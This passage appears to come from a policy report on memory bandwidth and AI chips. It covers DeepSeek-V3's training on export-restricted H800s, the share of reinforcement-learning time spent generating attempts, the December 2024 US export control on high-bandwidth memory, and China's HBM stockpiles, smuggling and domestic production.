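Recomputation makes a run's FLOP total ambiguous. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, distinguishes the operations counted by the six-per-weight formula from all the operations the chips execute, including recomputation. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, full recomputation would raise the total from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same model and text. A slightly larger run, at 8 × 10²⁴ by the formula, would reach 1.07 × 10²⁵ and cross the European Union's threshold if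 regulators counted every operation.

Sevilla and colleagues describe two ways to estimate a run's compute: counting the operations in the model, or multiplying chip time by peak speed and an assumed utilisation rate. The first leaves out recomputation. Whether the second includes it depends on how the utilisation rate was measured, and their suggested default of 30% for language models is too rough to show this. Counting recomputation would matter under a cap on executed operations, because a developer who had to recompute everything could do only three quarters as much training as a rival with enough memory to avoid it.

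### DeepSeek-V3 on restricted chips

DeepSeek-V3's training is the best-documented large run on deliberately weakened hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market by cutting the speed of the H100's links to other chips in the same server from 900 to 400 GB per second. The H800 kept the H100's HBM bandwidth and its arithmetic speed at 16-bit precision, so the run shows more about the effects of slow links than of slow memory.

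The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers on the model's hardware, reports that training took about 250 billion operations per token. That makes about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all.

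Sending tokens to experts on other servers took about as long as the computing itself, so chips that did the two in turn would have spent around half their time waiting. The engineers wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which pairs forward work with backward work so that the chips compute one while the data for the other is travelling. They avoided splitting individual matrices across chips, because this requires constant exchange over the links that NVIDIA had slowed. They also changed the model so that the eight specialised experts handling each token sit on at most four servers, which reduced traffic on the slowest part of the network. They did most of the matrix multiplication in 8-bit numbers, which need half the memory and bandwidth of 16-bit numbers. In smaller trial runs this raised the model's error by less than 0.25%.

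Memory capacity was less of a problem. At 16 bytes per weight, V3 would need about 10.7 TB, and the cluster had 164 TB. To save memory, the engineers still recomputed a few operations that take little compute. They call the overhead minor, so recomputation probably added little to the run's FLOP count.

Zhao and colleagues reported that a training step on this set-up took 19.9 seconds. Chips spent about 2.1 seconds of that waiting for work from other stages, and the optimiser update took 0.3 seconds. The update performs only a few operations on each number it reads, so memory bandwidth probably limits it, but it accounts for only 1.5% of the step. The chips reached 39% of their 16-bit peak. Most of the multiplication used 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so the run used closer to a fifth of the chips' theoretical peak. Some of the shortfall came from communication, since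 up to 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks were busy moving data. The timings do not separate out normalisation and other small steps that memory bandwidth may also slow down.

DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulatory constraints also held the company to just over two thousand. The H800 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, so the arithmetic test that BIS adopted in October 2023 covers both chips.

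Post-training took only 5,000 of V3's 2.79 million GPU-hours, about 0.2%, but that share was likely to grow. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, learned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and by 2025 Zhao and colleagues were calling the speed of generating samples a critical bottleneck in this kind of training. Their suggestions for future hardware include better chip-to-chip links and DRAM stacked directly on the processor, the latter mainly for fast inference.

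### Reinforcement learning as decode

In each step of reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at every task in a batch. A checker scores them, for instance by running the code or comparing the final answer, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The updated model then writes new attempts, because the old ones came from an earlier version. Developers use large batches to find enough successful attempts. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives about 8,000 attempts per step as typical for a 32-billion-weight model.

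The model writes its attempts by decoding, so memory bandwidth limits how fast it can write them, as *SortedRL* (2026) and *History Rhymes* (2025) both report. These two papers and *RollPacker* (2025) each propose a faster training system and report how much of the work goes into generation. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems and adds its own measurements.

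| Source | Task | Share spent generating attempts |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | Maths, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 91% of time |
| *History Rhymes* | Code, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84% of time |
| *History Rhymes* | Answers up to 32,000 tokens or longer | over 95% of time |
| *RollPacker* | Another language model scores the answers | 71% of time |
| *SortedRL* | Answers up to 16,000 tokens | up to 70% of compute |
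| Gholipour and colleagues | Long chains of reasoning | 58% of time |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Shorter, production-style answers | 49% of time |

The share rises with the length of the answers, and Gholipour and colleagues give this as the reason their figures are lower than those in earlier work. They also measured only the first 60 steps of a fairly small run. The figures above 90% are probably not typical of all reinforcement learning, because people who build faster generation systems have some reason to test them where generation is slowest.

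Generation takes so long because the chip runs far below its peak arithmetic rate while writing tokens. Writing a token takes two operations per weight, and learning from it once takes six, so generation does only a quarter of the total arithmetic. But the Qwen3-32B example in the previous section used about 2% of the H100's peak during decode, while DeepSeek's pre-training reached 39%. By a rough calculation at those rates, generation takes 87% of the time, close to what *History Rhymes* measured. If smaller caches let the chip reach 8% during decode, the share falls to about 62%.

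In the first case, doubling memory bandwidth would shorten the whole step by about 43%, compared with about 7% for doubling arithmetic speed. This is hard to see from a FLOP count, because generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOPs.

Memory capacity matters here as well. No user is waiting for any one attempt, so the developer can run as many on each chip as its memory will hold and accept slower progress on each attempt. The size of the KV cache then determines the batch size. Zhao and colleagues give 70 KB of cache per token for V3 and 516 KB for the 405-billion-weight Llama 3, so V3 can fit about seven times as many tokens into the same free memory.

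Some of the time in the table is unrelated to memory. In most of these systems, the update cannot start until the longest attempt is finished, so chips that finish early sit idle. When a model uses tools, it also waits for them to respond and has to reread its growing context in prefill, which needs arithmetic more than bandwidth. Some generation is also wasted. One common method scores each attempt against the others at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail.

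Many developers now run generation and updates at the same time on separate groups of chips, as *ReFlow* (2026) describes. This removes much of the waiting, and a developer could use the chips with the most memory bandwidth for generation. However, some attempts then come from an older version of the model, which can distort learning unless the software corrects for it.

### How far the claim holds

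This evidence only partly supports IAPS's three reasons. Memory bandwidth has little effect on how large a model a developer can pre-train, which depends more on memory capacity and the links between chips. DeepSeek trained a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights on chips with slowed links, and most of its engineering went into working around those links. More bandwidth helps developers use their chips efficiently, but mainly during reinforcement learning. For mixture-of-experts models, the network was the main difficulty in training, but memory becomes a bigger difficulty than the network when the finished model generates text.

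The value of memory bandwidth for training therefore depends on the share of a developer's chip time that goes to reinforcement learning. For V3, that share was almost zero. If a developer spent half its training chip time on reinforcement learning and 85% of that on generation, decode would take more than 40% of the total, and limited memory bandwidth would slow most of that decoding.

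## The December 2024 US control on high-bandwidth memory

Before December 2024, US export rules covered finished AI chips and the equipment for making them, but most Chinese companies could still buy HBM from abroad. A company could mount the stacks beside its own processor to make an AI chip that controls on chip exports didn't reach, because the finished chip never crossed a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this gap with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect on 2 December 2024 and appeared in the Federal Register on 5 December. Exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions, so sales could continue on the old terms for about four weeks.

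### Why BIS added memory

BIS reasoned that a processor cannot reach its full capability unless memory capacity and bandwidth grow along with its speed. Almost every chip for advanced AI data centres therefore uses HBM, which BIS calls critical to both training and inference at scale. The BIS argument restates the roofline rule, and it applies more to generating text than to pre-training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wanted the control to slow China's efforts to make advanced AI chips at home, because it said China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM. According to the BIS press release, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the whole package of rules aimed to slow China's development of AI with military uses and to impair its domestic semiconductor industry. The package also added controls on 24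 types of chip-making equipment and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

### Entry 3A090.c and the density test

The US list of controlled goods gives each type of item a number. Advanced chips come under entry 3A090, where paragraphs a and b set the thresholds for total processing performance (TPP). The December rule added paragraph c, which covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB per second per square millimetre:

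memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB per second ÷ area in square millimetres

BIS stated that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this figure. The entry also covers DRAM above this density that does not follow the HBM standards of JEDEC, the industry's standards body, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the control with a proprietary design.

The table applies the test to two generations of HBM, a GDDR7 chip (the memory on graphics cards) and a DDR5 chip (the memory in ordinary computers). The HBM bandwidths are the maximums that Ma and Patterson give for each generation. The GDDR7 chip has 32 data lines at 32 gigabits per second each, and the DDR5 chip has 16 lines at 6.4 gigabits per second each. The entry lists no areas, so the table uses assumed areas, rounded from typical package sizes. The last column shows the area at which each part would be at the threshold.

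| Part | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Assumed area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Area giving a density of 2 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E stack | 461 | 110 | 4.2 | 230 |
| HBM3E stack | 1,254 | 110 | 11.4 | 627 |
| GDDR7 chip | 128 | 170 | 0.75 | 64 |
| DDR5 chip | 12.8 | 100 | 0.13 | 6.4 |

The result would change only if the assumed areas were badly wrong. An HBM2E stack would need twice its assumed area to fall outside the entry, and a GDDR7 chip would need little more than a third of its assumed area to fall within it. BIS wanted this gap because it meant to target HBM narrowly, without restricting consumer memory. A test of bandwidth alone would have separated HBM from consumer memory less cleanly, because the first generation of HBM had a maximum of 128 GB per second per stack, the same as the GDDR7 chip in the table.

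BIS gave a different reason for choosing density, which was that a limit on bandwidth per stack would have been easy to avoid by using more, smaller stacks. The H100 has five stacks at 670 GB per second each. If the limit were, say, 500 GB per second per stack, a supplier could offer stacks with half the area and half the bandwidth, and a chip designer could use ten of them for the same total bandwidth. BIS thought this would add little cost. It would not help a supplier avoid a density limit, because halving both the bandwidth and the area leaves the density unchanged.

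The test does not depend on capacity, although BIS mentions capacity as well as bandwidth in its reasoning. A 24 GB stack and a 48 GB stack with the same bandwidth and area have the same bandwidth density.

When a stack comes inside a larger package, the exporter divides the stack's bandwidth by the area of the package. An HBM3 stack running at 819 GB per second would fall outside the entry in a package larger than about 410 square millimetres, or roughly 20 millimetres on a side. The buyer would then have to remove the stack before mounting it beside an AI processor. BIS did block one simpler way around the control, because the entry still covers a stack with a permanently attached logic chip if that chip only serves as a control interface for the memory.

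### Who needs a licence

Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the memory's destination and on where the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. The rule refers to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. These are the "listed countries" in the table.

| Destination of the HBM | Headquarters of the buyer or its parent | Requirement |
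|---|---|---|
| Listed country | Listed country | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Listed country | Anywhere else | Licence, with a presumption of approval |
| Anywhere else | Listed country | Licence, if the seller knows or has reason to know who the buyer is |
| Anywhere else | Anywhere else | No licence under this entry |

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence, as its parent does. An American company's factory in China also needs one but can normally expect to get it. The licence requirement also covers the software and technology for developing or producing HBM.

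The HBM control covered fewer countries than the controls on advanced chips, which BIS had extended to two more groups of countries in 2023 to prevent circumvention. But HBM does not qualify for two existing exceptions that let exporters ship certain chips, because BIS feared that buyers would divert the memory into chips for training AI models.

South Korean companies make much of the world's HBM, and US export law applies to them through foreign direct product rules. The rule for advanced computing covers an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software. It also covers an item if the factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment there, is itself a direct product of such technology. For example, if a Korean factory etched its wafers on a machine built from US designs, the resulting HBM would need a US licence for sale to a Chinese company, even if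 it contained no American parts. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes the change as an addition to the products covered by a rule that already existed for chips.

South Korea's industry ministry took the same view of the control's reach, noting that most of the world's chip makers use US technology, software and equipment, the Korean broadcaster KBS World reported in *Hàn Quốc ứng phó với biện pháp kiểm soát xuất khẩu*. The ministry expected some effect on Korean HBM makers but thought they could soften it by switching to forms of export that the rule allows. It did not expect any effect on Korean companies' plants in China that already had US approval as validated end users.

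### License Exception HBM

BIS left one way for older HBM to go to Chinese companies without a licence. License Exception HBM covers memory for Chinese-designed chips that fall below the thresholds for AI chips. The supplier must have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country and be able to show where the stacks went.

The stack's density must be below 3.3. At the maximum speeds Ma and Patterson give, an HBM2 stack must be larger than 93 square millimetres to meet this condition, an HBM2E stack larger than 140, and an HBM3 stack larger than 248. If real stacks are about 100 square millimetres, the exception covers some HBM2 and slower versions of later generations, but no HBM3 running at full speed. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), refers to "certain less advanced HBM units".

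The designer of the finished chip has to buy the memory directly, and the supplier has to ship it straight to the plant that will package it with the processor. Distributors cannot take part. The plant cannot be a facility in a listed country that also produces advanced chips. The remaining conditions depend on who owns the plant:

- If the plant belongs to a company from the United States or an allied country, it confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to the designer.
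- Any other plant sends the finished chips back to the memory supplier. The supplier counts the stacks inside them, compares the number with what it shipped, and only then sends the chips on to the designer.

If a supplier ships 10,000 stacks to a Chinese-owned plant for a chip that uses four, the plant should return 2,500 chips. If it returns 2,470, they contain 9,880 stacks, so 120 stacks, or 1.2% of the shipment, are missing. Any gap above 1% is a red flag, and the supplier must then hold the finished chips and stop sending HBM to both the designer and the plant until it resolves the gap. If it cannot, it must report the dates, quantities, companies, end use and the steps it has taken to BIS within 60 days of finding the gap. The text of the exception has no separate allowance for stacks that the plant spoils during packaging, so ordinary production losses could also trigger this process.

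BIS expected about ten such reports a year, which suggests it did not foresee heavy use. In most cases the finished chips must also stay below the thresholds in paragraphs a and b, which apply only to arithmetic performance. Under this exception, a Chinese designer's access to older HBM therefore depends on how fast its chip calculates, not on the total bandwidth of the stacks around it.

### Memory already inside a chip

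Paragraph c does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor if the combined product's main function is processing. An H100 contains five HBM stacks, but an exporter classifies it by its TPP and performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the national security concern is HBM sold on its own, and that the controls on the finished product are sufficient once the memory is inside it.

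This holds for a chip like the H100, whose TPP is far above the threshold, but not for one with little computing power and a lot of memory. A hypothetical chip could have the same memory as the H100, 80 GB at 3.35 terabytes per second, but perform only 90 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, about 9% of the H100's peak. Its TPP would be 1,440, below every threshold in paragraphs a and b.

In the Qwen3-32B example, serving eight conversations of 8,000 tokens takes only about 27 trillion FLOP/s. By the roofline rule, the hypothetical chip could therefore generate up to 335 tokens per second for those conversations, as many as the H100. It would be much slower at tasks limited by arithmetic. Prefill of one 8,000-token prompt would take nearly six seconds instead of about half a second, and pre-training would take roughly eleven times as long.

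Under the December rule, an exporter would have needed no licence under entry 3A090 to send China a chip with modest arithmetic performance and fast memory. NVIDIA's H20 already had a similar combination. BIS did not count the memory bandwidth of finished chips until its rule of January 2026. Leaving it out makes sense if BIS mainly feared large-scale pre-training, but BIS itself had called HBM critical to inference too.

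### Making HBM in China

A ban on imports gives Chinese companies a reason to make their own HBM, and the December rule was also meant to slow that. The vertical connections through a stack need deep, narrow holes in the silicon. BIS added controls on etching machines that can cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, remove more than 7 microns of silicon per minute, and keep the depth uniform to within 2% across a wafer. It also added controls on machines that later remove silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the ends of the connections.

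The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then rewrote its definition of advanced DRAM. Exporters need a licence to send many kinds of equipment and materials to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and the definition determines which memory factories count. The old definition covered DRAM whose smallest features were 18 nanometres or less. BIS said that it allowed factories to pack in much more memory with compact cells and vertical stacking, and that it did not capture HBM. The December definition covered DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or a capacity above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of stack or package.

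Stacking raises the second figure because each extra die adds capacity without adding area. A 24 GiB HBM3 stack holds about 206 gigabits, so it would exceed the limit unless it covered more than 700 square millimetres. Unlike the density test for imports, this definition depends on capacity.

### What the entry limits

Paragraph c controls components according to their performance. It does not cap how many stacks China may have, or how much memory bandwidth a company or data centre may build up. Stacks are counted only under License Exception HBM, to find out whether any have gone missing. The entry does not affect HBM that a Chinese company bought before the compliance date, or HBM made in China without the US technology that the foreign direct product rule covers.

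For a Chinese company buying from abroad, the entry is still close to a ban, because all HBM in production was above the line and BIS presumes it will deny a licence. The test matters more for the alternatives it leaves open, such as GDDR7 chips, which a Chinese designer can buy in any number without a licence under this entry. Matching the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second would take 27 of them, at 128 GB per second each. By the areas assumed above, they would cover about 4,600 square millimetres, compared with about 550 for five HBM stacks. The designer would have to connect them over longer wires, at a higher speed per line, through the limited space along the processor's edge. The entry therefore makes high bandwidth harder to achieve but does not cap it.

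The threshold is fixed, while ordinary memory improves with each generation. GDDR7, at 0.75 GB/s per mm², would need about 2.7 times its current bandwidth density to reach the threshold of 2. If a later type of graphics memory reached it, the entry would cover that memory too, because the entry's definition does not depend on the HBM standard.

### Later rules and the temporary licence

BIS issued another rule in January 2025 that amended and clarified parts of the December rule and extended its comment period to 14 March. A correction in February reprinted part of entry 3A090 and kept both the licence requirement for HBM and License Exception HBM.

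In the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also treated HBM as a sign that a chip is meant for AI. Since 2023, BIS had warned chip factories that an order for a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors probably required a licence. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its thresholds. Under the entry as BIS reprinted it, a factory must presume that an advanced processor comes under the strictest paragraph unless it can show otherwise. One way is to attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

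In November 2026 BIS introduced a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that gives companies from China, Macau or the other listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s. The rule covers items in entry 3A090 "other than 3A090.c", so it doesn't cover separate HBM stacks. The threshold is again based only on arithmetic performance, so the H200's extra bandwidth makes no difference to the total.

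The November rule, in force since 19 November, also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 measure that had introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, BIS also removed two licence exceptions and an authorisation for data centres. The summary does not list License Exception HBM as removed.

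BIS had earlier issued a temporary general licence, which companies can use without applying, so that foreign companies with operations in China could keep their supply chains running. The December 2024 rule widened the licence to cover HBM until 31 December 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. BIS described this as one year to adjust, although the end date is two years after the rule.

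The permission covers companies that operate in China but have their headquarters, and their parent's headquarters, outside the listed countries. They may bring in HBM to assemble, test, inspect or distribute products, as long as the final users of any AI chips are outside China and the other restricted destinations. If the memory goes into a product that the advanced-chip controls do not cover, such as consumer electronics, the product may be sold anywhere.

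Unless BIS extends the permission, these companies will need another authorisation from 1 January 2027. They can apply for individual licences, which BIS reviews with a presumption of approval, or use License Exception HBM for older stacks. That exception will also narrow when the permission ends, because it currently lets packaging plants owned by US or allied companies put older HBM into chips above the thresholds where the temporary licence allows it. The expiry would bring these companies more paperwork and possible delays. BIS would still apply a presumption of denial to applications from Chinese-owned chip makers.

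## What happened to China's memory supply after the control

Foreign HBM became scarce and expensive in China after December 2024, but Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, still shipped more AI chips each year. It first used memory that Chinese companies had bought before the deadline, then increasingly used slower memory. So far, the control has more clearly reduced the bandwidth of Huawei's chips than the number it ships.

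Most figures behind this account are estimates. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, listed its shares in Shanghai in July 2026 and publishes accounts, but Huawei has not disclosed who makes the memory for its Ascend AI chips. Analysts model its output from factory capacity and shipments. Reports of illegal sales come almost entirely from unnamed sources.

### Stockpiles bought before the deadline

In August 2024, before the control, three anonymous sources told Reuters that Huawei, Baidu and some Chinese start-ups had been stockpiling Samsung's HBM since the start of the year, according to Investor.bg's *Китайски компании трупат запаси от чипове на Samsung*. One source said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, which Huawei used in its Ascend chips. Samsung declined to comment.

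The main estimate of the total comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in the four weeks between the rule's announcement and its compliance date. Other suppliers and indirect shipments bring the total to 13 million. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most advanced chip of 2025, uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

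AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) also gives a total of 13 million stacks, 7 million in the final month and 6 million earlier, but attributes all of them to Samsung. Patel and colleagues attribute only 4.4 million of the 6 million to Samsung and count the other 1.6 million as reaching China from other suppliers or indirectly.

The timing of the 7 million stacks is also uncertain. Patel and colleagues place them in the one-month gap, but write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter". If the stacks left within the month, BIS could have prevented more than half of the stockpile by making the rule binding at once. If they left over the quarter, the bigger mistake was advance notice, since AI Frontiers reports that the US government had been signalling the control for nine months.

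Huawei probably did not control the whole stockpile, because Baidu and Tencent were buying too. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Even at eight stacks each, those chips would have used 10.5 million stacks, leaving enough in the stockpile for about 300,000 more 910Cs. Yet Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, later estimated that the remaining stock, plus HBM smuggled in 2025, could supply about 430,000 910Cs in 2026 and would run out that year. On that estimate, the stockpile delayed much of the control's effect on Huawei by about two years.

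### Memory sold inside packaged chips

China also obtained HBM through the exclusion for memory already packaged with a processor. In late 2024 and early 2025, according to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly sold China packages that combined Samsung HBM with very simple processors. The processors were weak enough to escape the controls, and the buyers wanted the memory. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this trade had stopped, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal after SemiAnalysis exposed the trade, but they said HBM might still be reaching China in other ways.

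In November 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that smugglers were using the same gap again, with memory from both Samsung and SK Hynix. A broker in Shenzhen put the price of one HBM3E stack at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*. A stack holds 24 or 36 GB, so that is about $110 to $170 per GB. Epoch AI assumed $15 per GB, which it called very conservative, when it estimated the cost of large-scale smuggling.

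Huawei probably does not pay the broker's price for most of its memory. Its best chip of late 2026, the Ascend 950DT, sells for about $37,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*. Six stacks at $4,000 each would cost nearly two thirds of that, before the processor and packaging.

The evidence for the scale of this trade is thin. The Information itself said the full extent was unclear, and Stan quotes TechRadar's objection that the report gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Reuters had already reported in September, citing three anonymous sources, that Chinese chip makers were relying more on grey-market HBM and typically paying several times the price outside China (carried by The Standard as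 *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*).

By May 2026 South Korean customs had found trade violations worth about $560 million, more than in all of 2025, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026). About a third involved strategic goods, a category that includes chips exported without permission or under false declarations. The figures don't separate HBM from other strategic goods, so they can't be converted into a number of HBM stacks.

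### CXMT's progress towards HBM

CXMT is growing fast, but it sells almost no HBM. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose more than sevenfold to 118.7 billion yuan, and its share of global DRAM revenue reached 9%, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) use the company's filings to put ordinary computer and phone memory at roughly 99% of its 2025 revenue. They estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers, the silicon discs from which dies are cut, for HBM.

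Wang, Xie and Patel expect the HBM figure to rise to about 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT has a financial reason to go more slowly, because the memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM more profitable than HBM. The company's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. The forecast assumes that the Chinese government will press CXMT to move wafers to HBM anyway.

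CXMT's HBM has so far arrived later than reports predicted:

- In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned large-scale manufacturing in 2026.
- In April 2026, according to Telepolis' *Chiny bawią się w obiecanki cacanki. Realnego postępu brak*, Chinese makers could manage only short trial runs, and many analysts doubted that full HBM3 production would begin that year.
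- By September, CXMT had reportedly begun risk production of the next generation, HBM3E. These are early batches that a factory makes before it has proved the process. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* adds that Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, were testing it and might use it in products in 2027.
- In November, the Tom's Hardware article on smuggling described CXMT's HBM3E yield, the share of its output that works, as low, without giving a number.

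Yield is a particular problem for HBM because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If each layer of an eight-die stack had a 95% chance of being sound and correctly bonded, only 66% of stacks would work. With twelve dies the share would fall to 54%.

On 25 November 2026, Downing (2026) concluded in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Epoch AI's model puts 2026 output from CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, at enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about a million 24 GB stacks at 96 GB per chip. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless "volume" means considerably more than a million stacks, or most of that output came late in the year.

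The control on HBM equipment has also had gaps. BIS left CXMT off the Entity List, and its rules exempt Japanese and Dutch suppliers. Patel and colleagues say CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and could still buy leading equipment for the vertical connections from Japan. According to AI Frontiers, CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM until 2026 or 2027, and would then struggle to expand or move to newer generations.

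Other Chinese efforts are further from production. YMTC, which mainly makes flash storage, is developing the vertical connections that HBM needs, according to TrendForce's summary of a Reuters report. CXMT may also be turning to custom three-dimensional DRAM, partly because it cannot get some HBM tools, according to *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026).

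### Huawei's own-brand memory

Huawei's Ascend 950PR uses memory branded HiBL 1.0, and the 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0. Huawei describes both as its own HBM but doesn't say who makes them. AI Frontiers suggested that the maker is either CXMT or Huawei itself with partners.

Epoch AI doubts that HiBL 1.0, the memory in Huawei's 950PR chip, is HBM in the usual sense. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM, and its bandwidth is only 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the 910C. Epoch AI thinks the memory is similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, where memory bandwidth matters less, and keeps scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has 4 terabytes per second.

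In the earlier Qwen3-32B example with eight users, memory bandwidth would limit a 950PR to 160 tokens per second and a 950DT to 400, compared with 335 on an H100.

Huawei expects its next decode chip, the 960DT, in early 2027. According to The Information's anonymous sources, the company has told some customers that the chip will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which they should find themselves. Huawei's researchers also plan to present the company's own HBM design in February 2027, with twice the data-pin density of current Korean products, but Sky News Arabia's *هواوي تكشف عن شريحة ذاكرة جديدة لمنافسة عمالقة الـ AI* says it is unclear how close the design is to production.

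### How many chips the memory allows

AI Frontiers estimated in February 2026 that Chinese makers could produce about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, enough for about 600,000 AI chips comparable to the H100. It assumed eight stacks per chip and that 70% of packaged chips would work. The result is right only if the 7 million are whole stacks:

7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 612,000 chips

If the 7 million were single dies, with eight to a stack, they would make 875,000 stacks and only about 77,000 working chips. Seven million stacks would be far more than other estimates. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI's model implies about a million for Huawei alone. AI Frontiers called its own numbers highly uncertain, and later reports of trial runs and low yields make 7 million stacks look too high.

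Epoch AI's model covers every source of memory, including the stockpile and slower DRAM. Its median estimate is 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The table lists each chip's bandwidth alongside those counts.

| Memory source | Ascend chip | Chips in 2026 | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Share of combined bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower DRAM, not standard HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | 1.6 | 31% |
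| Old stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 4.0 | 25% |
| HBM smuggled for the 950DT | 950DT | 80,000 | 4.0 | 8% |

Foreign HBM went into about a third of the chips but supplied 44% of the bandwidth. Together, the 1.5 million chips have about as much memory bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s, which is between 5 and 6% of what Epoch AI's figures imply for NVIDIA's 2026 output. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), Huawei's share is below 4%.

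Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that, without smuggling, Huawei's output would fall from 805,000 chips to about 300,000 in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it nearly doubled instead, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. The forecast for chips with Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000. The forecast for total output was too low because some of the stockpile remained and because Huawei found a use for slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models with large-scale inference or modern reinforcement learning.

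### Whether memory or processors hold Huawei back

Patel and colleagues argue that HBM is the limit because Chinese factories could make far more processors than Huawei can pair with memory. SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce millions of Ascend dies, and they expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 a month at comparable processes in 2026. They estimated that without the controls Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs that year. They also note that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors.

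Their estimate depends on SMIC's yield. Each 910C contains two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres, and a standard wafer has room for about 80 of them. Five million chips would need 10 million good dies. If half the dies worked, SMIC would use about 21,000 wafers a month, but at a 30% yield it would use about 35,000, more than half its expected capacity. At that yield, it would have to turn away much of its phone-chip business. Patel and colleagues themselves call SMIC's yields on these processes poor.

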